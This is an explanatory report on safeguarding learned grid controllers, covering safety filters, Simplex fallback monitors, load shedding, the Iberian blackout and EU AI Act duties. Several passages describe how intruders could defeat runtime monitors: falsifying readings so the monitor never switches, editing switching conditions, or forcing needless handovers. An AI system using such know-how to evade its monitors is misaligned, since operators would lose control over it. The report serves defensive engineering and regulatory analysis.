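
where k is a constant that the engineer chooses. Suppose frequency must not fall more than 0.07 hertz below normal and k is 2 per second. When frequency is 0.05 hertz below normal, h is 0.02 and frequency may fall by at most 0.04 hertz per second. At the limit itself, it may not fall any further.

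Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026), in *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, applied this principle to the inverters of a simulated 39-bus grid. Their filters supplemented conventional controllers, but the same check could be applied to the output of a learned controller. Demand suddenly rose by 525 megawatts in total. Without the filters, frequency at several inverters fell more than 0.07 hertz below normal, which was the limit. With the filters, frequency stayed within the limit at every inverter.

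Like primary control, each filter relies on frequency measured on site, so the only measurement error that can affect it is a local one. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese calculated an upper bound on how far their filter can deviate from an ideal one. Part of that bound comes from measurement error and remains even if the filter reacts almost instantly. If a local reading were always 0.02 hertz too high, the filter would let the true frequency fall to 0.09 hertz below normal.

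*Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) suggests placing a similar filter after automatic generation control to keep its commands from overloading lines. This is a research proposal that has not yet been tested. The filter would itself depend on readings of the flows on those lines.

### The cost in performance and computing time

A filter lowers performance whenever it blocks an action that would have been harmless. In the first example, a margin for meter error cuts the permitted increase from 20 to 10 megawatts, and a more expensive plant may have to supply the rest. If the filter corrects many commands every day, either its limits are too strict or the controller is poorly suited to the grid. Staff should find out which before they loosen any limit.

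The time available for the check depends on the controller. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese found no violations when their filter's time constant, a measure of how slowly it responds, was up to about 0.012 seconds. With slower filters, frequency began to cross the limit. An ideal filter would also need data from the whole grid and a joint calculation for all the inverters, so they used a simple local calculation at each inverter instead.

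Congestion management leaves more time to check actions, but there can still be too many to check. Malik calls the extra computing time negligible without giving figures, and the filter in that study had few alternatives to check. On larger grids, a single substation can have more than 65,000 possible configurations. If each simulation took a hundredth of a second, checking them all would take almost 11 minutes, more than twice the five minutes between decisions. A practical filter therefore searches a short list of alternatives and may miss the best one. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) names large grids and uncertain data as the main unsolved problems for safe learned control in general.

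### When no action satisfies every limit

The limits sometimes conflict. Suppose a neighbouring line fails and the flow on the line in the example jumps to 120 megawatts. Bringing it back to 100 would require the plant to lower its output by 40 megawatts, but the ramp limit allows only 25 in five minutes. No command satisfies both limits, so a filter that only rejects unsafe commands would leave the flow at 120.

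The usual solution is to replace some limits with penalties for exceeding them. The plant cannot physically change its output faster than its ramp limit, so the filter has to relax the line limit. In a simple version, the filter minimises the squared correction plus a weight multiplied by the squared overload. If the controller proposes no change, the result depends on the weight.

| Weight on the overload | Change in output (megawatts) | Flow after five minutes (megawatts) |
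|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8 | 116 |
| 4 | −20 | 110 |
| 100 | −25 | 107.5 |

A low weight leaves the line more overloaded than necessary, so the weight needs the same protection against unauthorised changes as the limits. This kind of filter may also allow a small overload even when a fully safe action exists, because it balances the overload against the size of the correction.

*Power System CBFs* (Albustami, Taha and Johnson, 2026) describes such a filter, designed to work with any existing controller, including a learned one. In one simulation on a small model grid, demand rose by 5 percent. Without the filter, the gap between the voltage and its limit shrank to about 0.7 percent of normal voltage. With the filter, the smallest gap was about 2.2 percent. The paper also gives a method for proving that the grid and filter together stay within limits, but the guarantee holds only while a safe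 action exists, so the proofs use a gentler test in which demand rises by 2 percent.

At some buses, a filter has no safe action available. Albustami and colleagues excluded two generator buses on a 39-bus grid because their voltage was already below the limit before any disturbance. They also could not protect buses without a generator, because the filter had no equipment there to change the voltage.

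A filter can also be unable to enforce a limit when equipment reaches its maximum power. When Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese limited the power that their inverters could add, two inverters reached their maximum and the frequency at one of them fell below the limit, although the filter was working as designed. An operator who relies on a filter therefore needs enough power in reserve for the corrections it may have to make. The operator also has to decide in advance which limits the filter may relax, in what order, and when it should hand over to another controller.

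## Backup controls for when the AI fails or is distrusted

A fallback controller is a simpler, well-understood controller that takes over running the grid when a filter has no safe command left or staff no longer trust the learned controller. The handover can use the Simplex design, which engineers first developed to test new controllers safely on working equipment. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the design has three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them.

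The Simplex design suits learned controllers because engineers need to verify only the simple parts. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it because realistic learned systems cannot yet be completely verified. Simplex takes control away from the learned controller until conditions improve, whereas a safety filter corrects individual commands and leaves the learned controller in charge.

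### When the monitor has to switch

Suppose a power line with a limit of 300 megawatts is carrying 285, and the learned controller's commands are raising the flow by 6 megawatts a minute. The fallback controller can reduce that rate by only 3 megawatts a minute each minute, so the flow would climb another 6 megawatts over two minutes before levelling off at 291.

A state is recoverable if the fallback controller can take over in that state and keep the grid within its limits. In this example, a flow that is rising by r megawatts a minute climbs another r²/6 megawatts after the handover. If the meter showed 285 megawatts and the flow were rising by 12 megawatts a minute instead of 6, it would climb another 24 and reach 309, so the state would already be unrecoverable.

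A monitor that checks the line once a minute must therefore look one minute ahead.

| Minute | Flow (megawatts) | Peak if the fallback takes over now | Peak if it takes over a minute later | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 285 | 291 | 297 | Leave the learned controller in charge |
| 1 | 291 | 297 | 303 | Switch |

Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, express this rule with a barrier certificate. This is a function h of the grid's state that is negative in every unsafe state. Wherever h is positive, the fallback controller can keep the grid safe. In the example, h is 300 minus the flow minus r²/6. The monitor switches if

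ĥ − λ ≤ 0

where ĥ is the predicted value of h after the next control step, given the command that the learned controller proposes, and λ is the largest possible error in that prediction. At minute 1, ĥ is 300 − 297 − 6, or −3, so the monitor switches. It also switches if the state comes too close to the edge of the range for which λ is valid. Damare and colleagues proved that this rule keeps the system safe if it starts in a recoverable state. The proof assumes that their equations describe the system correctly.

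The monitor must switch early if the fallback controller is weak. If the example's fallback controller could reduce the rate of rise by only 1 megawatt per minute each minute, the flow would climb another 18 megawatts after a handover, so switching at 285 megawatts would be too late. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for mobile robots by choosing among several fallback controllers as conditions change. This lets the high-performance controller keep running over a wider range of conditions.

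### Handing over without a jump

Switching controllers suddenly can itself disturb the grid. Suppose plant A has a setpoint of 480 megawatts, and the fallback controller, running in the background, would set it to 450. A direct switch would command an immediate drop of 30 megawatts.

Engineers use bumpless transfer to avoid a sudden jump in the command when a fallback controller takes over from the AI. Many simple controllers calculate a command by adding two numbers, one proportional to the present error and one that accumulates past errors. If the AI's last command was 480 megawatts and the present error contributes 10, the software sets the accumulated part to 470, so the fallback controller's first command is also 480. If the fallback controller is aiming for 450, its command then moves there at the plant's ramp limit, which takes six minutes at 5 megawatts a minute.

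The backup controller should start from the last setpoint the plant received after any safety checks, because the learned controller's latest proposal may be the harmful command that caused the switch. Engineers also have to include the backup's slow start when they calculate which states are recoverable, or the monitor will switch too late.

### Returning control

A monitor that returned control to the learned controller as soon as the danger passed might switch back and forth many times. Damare and colleagues' monitor therefore waits until h is at least m times the amount by which it changes in one step, with m greater than 1. For example, suppose m is 3, each step lasts one minute, and h is 10 megawatts. If h changes by 4 megawatts a minute, it must be at least 12 megawatts, so the fallback controller stays in charge. Once the change slows to 2 megawatts a minute, h needs to be only 6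 megawatts, and the learned controller can take over again. The state must also be well inside the range for which the predictions hold.

This rule tests only whether the grid is safe for the moment, not whether the cause of the problem has gone. After suspected tampering, staff should compare the measurements with an independent source and check the signature on the model file. They can then run the learned controller in shadow mode, in which it calculates commands that the software records but does not send. A named person should decide when the controller returns to live operation.

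Damare and colleagues also retrained their learned controller while the fallback was in control, to make it less likely to repeat its mistake. This is risky after an attack, because the intruder's false data could end up in the training data. The retrained model would also no longer match the file that the testers signed.

### Results on a simulated microgrid

Damare and colleagues tested the design on a simulated microgrid with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. The learned controller had to keep the solar inverter's voltage within 3 percent of its target. The fallback was a conventional droop controller, which adjusts voltage in proportion to the power imbalance. Each control step lasted 3.2 milliseconds.

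In normal operation with only the solar panels connected, the learned controller brought the voltage to its target in 67.5 milliseconds on average, compared with 102.3 milliseconds for the fallback. It also kept the voltage about four times closer to the target afterwards. The monitor never switched during these runs.

To check whether the monitor was too cautious, the researchers replaced the controller with a faulty one that kept raising the voltage. The monitor switched to the backup after 127.4 steps on average, and the voltage would have crossed its limit after 130.2. This left little of the controller's working range unused, but the margin was only about 9 milliseconds. A delay that long in the monitor's own data could have made the switch too late.

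The researchers then searched 100,000 starting states for cases in which a small change led the learned controller to a dangerous action. They found eight in one arrangement of the microgrid, six in another and five in a third. The learned controller alone broke the voltage limit in all 19 cases, but with Simplex the voltage stayed within the limit every time. Retraining removed the weakness in all 19 cases when m was 3 or 4, but not when m was 2.

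This is good evidence that a fallback can contain a learned controller's mistakes, but weaker evidence that it can do so when measurements are false. The researchers appear to have started the microgrid in the dangerous states, so the monitor had correct data. In the example of the 300-megawatt line, an intruder who subtracted 20 megawatts from every reading would make the monitor predict a margin of 17 megawatts at minute 1 instead of −3, so it would not switch to the fallback. Like a safety filter, the monitor needs measurements that the intruder cannot reach through the learned controller's data link. The test runs also lasted only ten seconds and used a small grid, and Damare and colleagues left noise and uncertainty in the equations to future work.

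### The grid's other safeguards

A fallback controller is one of several safeguards, most of which are much older than learned controllers. Each has its own weaknesses.

| Safeguard | What activates it | What could disable it |
|---|---|---|
| Protective relay | Current or voltage measured on site | Altered or badly chosen settings |
| Automatic load shedding | Low frequency measured on site | The same fault or false setting at many substations |
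| Reserve plants | A signal or call from the control room | Lost communications; plants out of service |
| Second control centre | Loss of the main one | Software, settings and accounts copied from the main one |
| Manual operation | A decision by staff | Too few trained people; too little time |

Automatic load shedding disconnects some customers to save the rest of the grid when generation falls far short of demand. A draft of the European Commission's *network code on electricity emergency and restoration* (2016) requires grid companies in continental Europe to disconnect a first 5 percent of total load when grid frequency falls to 49 hertz. It sets the first step at 48.8 hertz in Great Britain and at 48.85 hertz in Ireland, where the step covers 6 percent.

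In North America, NERC's *Standard PRC-006-2*, an older version of the rule, requires load shedding that can handle a generation shortage of up to 25 percent of demand. Simulations must show frequency settling between 59.3 and 60.7 hertz. If a region with 10,000 megawatts of demand became isolated with only 7,500 megawatts of generation, its relays would have to disconnect about 2,500 megawatts of demand.

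These relays do not depend on the learned controller or the control room, so they still work if an intruder controls both. But they act late and cut off supply, so relying on them instead of a fallback controller would turn many controller faults into local power cuts.

### Why copies may fail together

A majority vote among three sensors works well only if their faults are independent. If each sensor fails 1 percent of the time, the chance that at least two have failed at once is

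3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298

or about 0.03 percent.

Suppose that a fault in a shared power supply or shared software disables all three sensors 0.1 percent of the time. The chance that the vote fails rises to about 0.13 percent, more than four times as high. Using five sensors instead of three would cut the risk from independent faults to 0.001 percent, but the risk from shared faults would stay at 0.1 percent, so the total would fall only to about 0.1 percent.

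A stolen password that gives access to all three sensors is also a shared cause, and voting gives no protection against its holder.

A second learned controller trained on the same data makes a poor fallback because it may misjudge the same rare situations as the original. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that ordinary redundancy remains vulnerable to design faults, which are common in learned components. According to *GURU* (2026), the main concern about common-cause failures in digital nuclear controls is software faults shared by every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs.

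A backup controller with a different design can still fail alongside the AI if both run on one computer, use the same sensors or accept the same administrator's login. Separation matters most for the monitor that switches control to the backup, because someone who can edit the conditions for switching can keep a harmful controller in charge. The monitor should have its own hardware, accounts and measurements. Different designs cost more to buy and maintain, so companies will probably have to reserve them for the parts whose joint failure would do the most harm.

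### How protective disconnections spread the Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost all power. A 49-member expert panel investigated the blackout for ENTSO-E. Its final report, summarised in ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), attributes the blackout to many interacting causes, none of them a cyberattack. The Sun (Malaysia) reported that, after the panel's interim report in October 2025, the chair of ENTSO-E's board said nothing in the findings indicated a cyberattack.

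The immediate problem was high voltage. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. A plant that absorbed 20 units of reactive power at full output would absorb 10 at half output and none after disconnecting.

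Shortly after noon, operators damped two episodes of power swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which also raised the voltage. The remaining events of the blackout took less than 90 seconds, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) and POWER's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 megawatts, and voltage rises |
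| 12:32:57 | Overvoltage protection disconnects a transformer near Granada, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect in several regions |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal start to lose step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
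| 12:33:24 | The direct-current line to France, the last link, disconnects |

Each disconnection protected some equipment from high voltage but removed plants that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and set off more disconnections. POWER reports that some plants had protection thresholds below the required level, and some disconnected instantly instead of waiting for a brief peak to pass. Better settings would have kept more plants connected, but Spanish rules left little margin, because they allowed the grid to reach 435 kilovolts and required some plants to stay connected only up to that voltage.

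Load shedding worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. It responds to low frequency, and the frequency fell only after the voltage had caused many plants to disconnect. There was also very little time. INESC TEC (2025) found that frequency in Portugal changed by more than 1.5 hertz per second, fast enough to go from 50 hertz to the 49-hertz threshold within two thirds of a second. Disconnecting customers can also raise voltage, because lightly loaded lines tend to have higher voltages.

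Manual backup was also too slow. Spain had shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, but staff had to connect them by hand. At 12:32 only about 58 percent of their capacity was in use, and operators did not have time to connect the rest. Operators had disconnected some of these reactors earlier because the voltage was low during the power swings.

The disconnections at the French border probably helped contain the disturbance, since the rest of Europe was hardly affected. The same kind of protection can therefore stop a disturbance in one place and spread it in another.

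A fallback rule that might be safe for one device may be unsafe when many devices share it. Suppose 200 solar farms used learned controllers that disconnected the farm whenever their monitors detected a problem. If a storm or a false voltage signal triggered all 200 at once, the grid would lose their generation and voltage support together. A better fallback would keep each farm connected and regulate its voltage with a simple local rule. Engineers should also test what happens when many farms switch to it in the same second.

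### Attackers who force a needless fallback

An intruder may want the fallback controller to take over. False data that sets off an alarm, as described in earlier sections, could also trigger a handover. Suppose the fallback costs $2,000 an hour more to run because it uses expensive power plants more often. Two false triggers a day, each leaving the fallback in control during a three-hour check, would cost $12,000 a day without damaging any equipment.

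The greater danger is that staff stop trusting the monitor and switch it off. An intruder might also force a switch to the simple controller just before a disturbance it handles badly.

To reduce these risks, a company can have the monitor require two independent measurements to agree before it switches for a minor reason, but the monitor should still switch at once when the grid is close to an unrecoverable state. The fallback controller should be good enough to run for days, so that nobody feels pressured to restore the learned controller before finding the cause. Some newer designs also try to avoid unnecessary handovers. *Synergistic Simplex* describes one of these, Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller passes some information to the complex one.

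Making the monitor less sensitive would also reduce needless handovers, but it would give the fallback controller less room to recover. In the 300-megawatt line example, waiting one more minute raises the peak from 297 megawatts to 303, which overloads the line. Tolerating some false triggers is usually better than risking that overload, provided the fallback works well.

### Keeping manual operation usable

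If both controllers fail, human operators have to take over, as they did in Ukraine. They get less practice at this the better a learned controller works. If it fails once every two years and a control room has five shift teams, each team would deal with a real failure once in ten years on average, and some operators might never see one. Operators may know how to switch off the controller but still be slow to judge which power plants to adjust or which lines to switch.

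Spain's recovery from its blackout revealed other hidden weaknesses. Grid companies had to start with plants that can run without power from the grid, then reconnect other plants and customers step by step while keeping supply and demand equal. POWER reports that several regional attempts failed and that those regions had to wait for power from their neighbours. Some areas of Spain were without electricity for up to 16 hours. The Spanish competition regulator called the recovery "swift and effective" but found that nobody had tested the whole process comprehensively (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*). Some of the plants in the emergency plans were also unavailable when operators needed them.

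The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017) requires tests of load-shedding relays, communication systems, control room tools and restoration plans. The expert panel on the Iberian outage also called for regular tests of plants that can start without grid power, according to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026).

Testing a backup more often reduces the time it spends out of order with a hidden fault. Suppose a backup develops such a fault once in ten years on average, and staff find and repair it only at the next test. With yearly tests, each fault lasts about half a year on average, so the backup is out of order about 5 percent of the time. Testing every three months reduces this to about 1.25 percent, and monthly testing to about 0.4 percent.

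Tests should not be too frequent, because each handover carries some risk and the fallback may be more expensive to run. A reasonable plan for a learned controller might be to hand control to the fallback for an hour each month on a calm day, and to have every shift team practise in a simulator without either controller every three months. Once a year, staff could run part of the real grid by hand while the learned controller runs in shadow mode, then compare its decisions with their own. These intervals are a matter of judgement, and a company should shorten them if tests keep finding faults or if staff turnover is high.

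Some exercises should include conditions that make a real handover hard, such as false readings, a missing colleague or no telephone connection to a power plant. Voice communication failed at some plants and distribution companies during the Iberian recovery. Staff should also practise returning control to the AI, because a rushed return could reinstate a compromised model.

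## What the EU AI Act requires of AI in electricity grids

The European Union's AI Act permits high-risk AI systems under certain conditions. Article 15 requires them to be accurate, robust and secure, which covers much of what earlier sections described. A learned grid controller has to meet these requirements only if it counts as a safety component, and the Act leaves room for disagreement about whether it does.

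### Which grid systems count as high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists uses that make an AI system high-risk. Point 2 covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

The AI Act's original definition of a safety component, quoted in the Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector*, covers a component that either fulfils a safety function or endangers the health and safety of persons or property if it fails or malfunctions. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) kept both criteria and specified that a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property.

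The provider of the system determines its intended purpose. The Act defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under their own name (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a consolidated text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). A grid company that builds a controller for its own use is therefore a provider too.

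The same regulation added two paragraphs to Article 6 of the Act. Under paragraph 1a, a system is not a safety component if it is used only for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, automation, convenience or similar functions. Under paragraph 1b, it is still a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, paragraph 1a seems to exclude a program that its provider describes as a way to lower the cost of redispatch, but paragraph 1b may bring it back in if a wrong command could overload a line and start a fire. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* likewise concludes that the consequences of a malfunction alone can make a system a safety component.

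The new definition took effect on 27 July 2026 but changes little in practice yet, because the duties for high-risk systems in Annex III, and the new paragraphs of Article 6 as they affect those systems, apply only from 2 December 2027. The duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. For AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as lifts, they apply from 2 August 2028. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these dates are fixed and companies should not plan on a further extension.

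Systems already in use before December 2027 are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The European Union applies this exemption to a type and model, so a manufacturer can keep selling an unchanged controller after the deadline if it lawfully sold or installed one unit before. It is unclear whether retraining a controller on new data counts as a significant design change. If it does not, a controller installed in November 2027 could run for many years, with regular retraining, without having to meet Article 15. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but the Act does not make clear whether state-owned grid companies count as public authorities.

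### The Commission's draft guidelines

In May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, which include examples from each sector. The Florence School of Regulation expected the final version by the end of the year, and the Commission does not appear to have published it yet. The final text may differ from the draft, which is older than the new definition.

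The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) leaves authoritative interpretation of the Act to the Court of Justice of the European Union, and even the final guidelines will not be binding.

The draft treats an AI system as a safety component only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure. A system can do this by detecting danger, finding worn parts that need maintenance, preventing or limiting damage, triggering a safe stop, or supervising another safety system. Systems that only inform, support or optimise do not count, nor do systems that serve only cybersecurity. The draft gives several examples from electricity supply.

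| Use of the AI system | Classification in the draft |
|---|---|
| Detecting anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | High-risk |
| Protecting the perimeter of a site with cameras, radar or drone control | High-risk |
| Forecasting demand to optimise the grid, with core safety functions handled separately | Not high-risk |
| Monitoring the grid's communication networks for cyber threats | Not high-risk |
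| Warning the control room of a likely outage, as one of several safety measures | Not high-risk |
| Detecting anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check | Not high-risk |
| Forecasting grid imbalances under human supervision | Not high-risk |

The first and sixth examples are hard to reconcile, because a detector that flags unusual readings while the grid is running, so that an operator can decide what to do, fits both. The Commission may want to separate detectors that support urgent decisions about critical functions from those that help improve operations later. But in explaining the sixth example, it also includes anomalies that an operator checks during operation, and concludes that such a system lacks a direct safety function.

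It is also unclear how a human operator affects a system's classification. In its general section on Annex III, the European Commission states that human involvement doesn't affect whether a system's purpose falls within the list, and that a provider can't avoid the high-risk category simply by adding a human reviewer. Yet the exclusion of several electricity examples relies on a person making the final decision.

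Another factor in the draft is whether a redundant or backup system could prevent the harm. This is a reasonable measure of danger, but a company with a good fallback controller may be able to argue that its learned controller is not a safety component. Article 15 would then not apply, so it would not require the company to maintain the fallback.

### Only companies that a government has designated

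Under the draft, a system is high-risk only if an EU country has formally identified the organisation using it as a critical entity under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. The same controller could therefore be high-risk at a national transmission operator but not at a small local operator.

The Act uses the definition of critical infrastructure in the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. The European Commission interprets this as covering only infrastructure whose operator has been formally designated a critical entity, though a court might interpret it more broadly. The Commission's test is clear, but providers may not be able to apply it, because a grid company does not have to tell suppliers that it has been designated. The Commission suggests that the company can instead require compliance in its purchase contract. A cautious provider that hoped to sell to large operators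 would probably build every grid controller to the high-risk standard.

Point 2 can cover power generation, demand response, energy storage and the coordination of many small devices if the company is a critical entity. It does not cover AI inside nuclear power plants, except possibly in the plants' electrical parts.

### Three grid systems under these tests

Assume in each case that the user is a critical entity.

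| System | For high-risk status | Against | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser on line switching | Supports decisions about load distribution | Only recommends; may serve mainly to cut costs | Probably outside |
| Controller that changes generator setpoints | Acts directly on equipment to prevent overloads | May count as optimisation; backups exist | Unsettled, but probably inside if it enforces line limits |
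| Detector that can trigger a shutdown | Acts directly to prevent damage | A backup may do the same job | Probably inside |

An adviser such as TenneT's GridOptions resembles the outage warning and the recommendation tools that the Commission does not count as high-risk. Its classification could change if it became the control room's main way of noticing dangerous overloads, because it would then be closer to the anomaly detector that the Commission does count as high-risk.

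The controller is harder to classify. In the earlier example, it moves production between two plants to relieve an overloaded line. This prevents physical damage, which suggests that the controller is high-risk. The Commission's road traffic examples also support this reading, since they classify a system that adjusts traffic lights itself as high-risk, but not one that only analyses traffic.

A provider could argue that its controller is not a safety component because the controller's purpose is to reduce costs, and a safety filter and protective relays would stop a dangerous command. It could also cite recital 55 of the Act, which describes safety components of critical infrastructure as not necessary for the infrastructure to function. A controller that runs the grid day to day may be necessary in that sense, which would exclude some of the most important controllers. The recital is a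 weak reason to exclude a controller whose failure would endanger people, because paragraph 1b of Article 6 is binding law and a recital only helps to interpret it.

A detector that disconnects a power plant is the clearest case of a safety component, because the Commission names a safe stop in dangerous conditions as an example of a safety function. A detector that only alerts security staff to an intruder on the network would not count as one, because it serves cybersecurity alone. Splitting detection and disconnection between two AI programs would not avoid the classification, since the draft treats programs with a combined purpose as one system.

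The answers therefore rest on sources of very different authority.

| Point | Basis |
|---|---|
| Safety components in electricity supply are high-risk | The Act |
| Danger from a malfunction can make a system a safety component | The Act |
| Tools solely for cybersecurity are outside | Recital 55 and the draft guidelines |
| The user must be a designated critical entity | The draft guidelines |
| A backup counts against high-risk status | The draft guidelines |
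| A controller that enforces line limits is high-risk | Inference from the Act and the draft |

Article 6(3) of the Act exempts systems on the Annex III list that do only narrow procedural or preparatory work. This exemption will rarely matter for AI in electricity grids because, as McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains, a system that directly protects infrastructure does more than that.

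### Whether the scope is too narrow

The main argument for a narrow scope is that the duties for high-risk systems are costly and most grid AI poses little direct danger. Providers have to manage risks, document the system, control the quality of its data and keep records. If these duties applied to demand forecasting, a utility might keep using a less accurate method. The European Union gave a related reason for changing the definition, saying that the old one was unclear and risked classifying systems as high-risk without good cause. Grids also have relays and other protection that work without AI.

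Critics reply that systems with no direct protective role can still harm the public. The Florence School of Regulation reports that stakeholders and researchers often call the definition too narrow, because it may leave out uses such as managing customers' demand. The Commission accepts, for example, that a malfunction in a system that forecasts imbalances could mislead market participants and affect grid stability, but it still places the system outside the definition because the system has no direct link to harm.

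The Commission's test of physical integrity might also exclude an AI system that could cause a long outage without damaging any line or transformer. In the Iberian blackout, devices that protected equipment from high voltage helped to cause a long outage. Such an outage can endanger people who depend on medical equipment or heating, so the second half of the legal definition arguably still covers an AI system that could cause one.

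The designation requirement could also miss risks that many small companies create together. If 200 solar farms had 200 different owners, perhaps none of the owners would be a critical entity, but a fault in the controller they all used could disconnect every farm at once.

The case for excluding forecasts is reasonable where other controls can correct a bad one, but it is much weaker for a program that commands power plants directly. A fair rule would be based on the harm the program could do to the grid if it failed, and would count a backup only if tests show that the same intruder or fault could not disable both the program and its backup.

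Classification mainly affects what companies must do before an accident, because the Act contains no rules on compensation. The Florence School of Regulation notes that someone who suffers a loss that EU product liability law does not cover, such as damage to the network itself, must rely on national law.

### What Article 15 requires

The European Union's 2026 amendments to the Act did not change the wording of Article 15. Among the systems listed in Annex III, outside assessment bodies currently have a role only for biometric ones, so the provider of a grid system assesses the system's compliance itself. National authorities supervise compliance.

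Article 15 states its requirements in ordinary words, without the numbers engineers would expect. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identified several legal shortcomings in its terms. They concluded that both robustness and cybersecurity require resilience against disruptions to performance. The Act roughly uses robustness for accidental errors and cybersecurity for deliberate attacks, whereas machine learning researchers often use robustness for both. A provider that reports only that its controller is "robust" may therefore have tested it against only errors or only attacks.

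A high-risk system must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must state the system's accuracy, and how it was measured, in the instructions for use.

For a congestion controller, the provider could report how often every line stayed within its limit in each season, and repeat the measurement after installation. If the controller kept every line within its limit in 99.9 percent of five-minute steps, at least one line would still be overloaded in about 105 steps a year, or nearly nine hours. If a new wind farm changed the flows and the figure dropped to 99.5 percent, the total would rise to about 44 hours. The Act does not state whether 99.9 percent is appropriate, or whether 99.5 percent is still consistent with it.

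Accuracy is an awkward measure for a controller because several actions may be good at any moment. The size and duration of overloads matter more than how often the controller's action matches the one an expert would choose.

**Resilience to errors.** The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that come from people or other systems. The provider must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. It could test the controller with missing readings, stuck meters and conflicting data, and report how much performance the controller lost and how long it took to recover, as in the INESC TEC study.

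The Act sets no numerical threshold for resilience. The agent in that study lost little of its reward in most tests with random errors. Such a loss might be acceptable if it came from extra switching costs, but not if it came from a few serious overloads. "As resilient as possible" also leaves open how much a provider must spend. Taken literally, it would require any measure that helps, even a safety margin that left half of the lines' capacity unused. A more practical reading would require every measure whose benefit justifies its cost, but the provider would then have to defend its judgement of which measures qualify.

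Article 15 mentions backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve robustness but does not require them in every case. A provider that relies on a fallback controller could submit the conditions for switching to it, the results of test handovers and evidence that it has its own measurements and user accounts.

The number of tests needed is also an open question. Twelve successful monthly handovers are encouraging, but a system with an independent 10 percent chance of failing each one would still pass all twelve 28 percent of the time. Tests on calm days also reveal little about how handovers would go in a storm. The provider should therefore combine tests on the real grid with many simulated failures.

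The Act requires providers of AI systems that continue to learn after being put into service to eliminate or reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Providers must also deal with any loops that remain.

Suppose a controller always acts before the flow on a line reaches 280 megawatts, and its developers retrain it every month on records of its own operation. The records contain no flows above 280 megawatts, so after a year of retraining the model may no longer respond well to a flow of 308 megawatts. The provider could mix simulated overloads into the training data and test each new version on the same set of difficult cases. It could also stop the model from learning while in use, which would also keep the model file matching its signature.

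The Act does not make clear whether a model "continues to learn" if developers retrain it by hand twice a year, or what "biased" means for a power flow. A controller with a fixed model also affects its own next readings, because its actions change the grid, but the clause does not seem to cover that ordinary feedback.

**Attacks.** The system must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to threats including poisoned training data, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to mislead the model, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

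A provider could show signed model files, records of where the training data came from and the results of simulated attacks. Those results need to describe the simulated attacker. The INESC TEC agent withstood gradient-based changes but not a trained attacker, so reporting only the first test would be misleading. The Act does not specify how much the simulated attacker should know, how many readings it can change or how large the changes can be.

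It is also unclear how far the provider's duty extends beyond the AI system. If an intruder falsifies two meters so that a line carrying 308 megawatts appears to carry 284, the controller may respond correctly to the false figure. The weakness is in the meters or their communication links, which another company may have built. The provider could reasonably argue that this is not a vulnerability of its system. But if it knows that the controller depends on unprotected readings, it should at least state what protection the grid company must supply.

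The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, can make it easier to prove that a high-risk system meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. A system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential cybersecurity requirements also counts as meeting those of Article 15, as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers the Article 15 requirements. The European Union repeated this existing rule in the AI Act in 2026 to make it more visible. The rule does not apply to accuracy or robustness, and a grid company that builds a controller solely for its own use may not be able to use it.

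Providers must also report serious incidents, which include "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, according to Osborne Clarke's consolidated text. The 2015 power cut in Ukraine was serious, but staff reversed it within hours, so a similar outage caused by an AI controller might not meet that part of the definition. It would still count if it led to a death or to serious harm to health, property or the environment.

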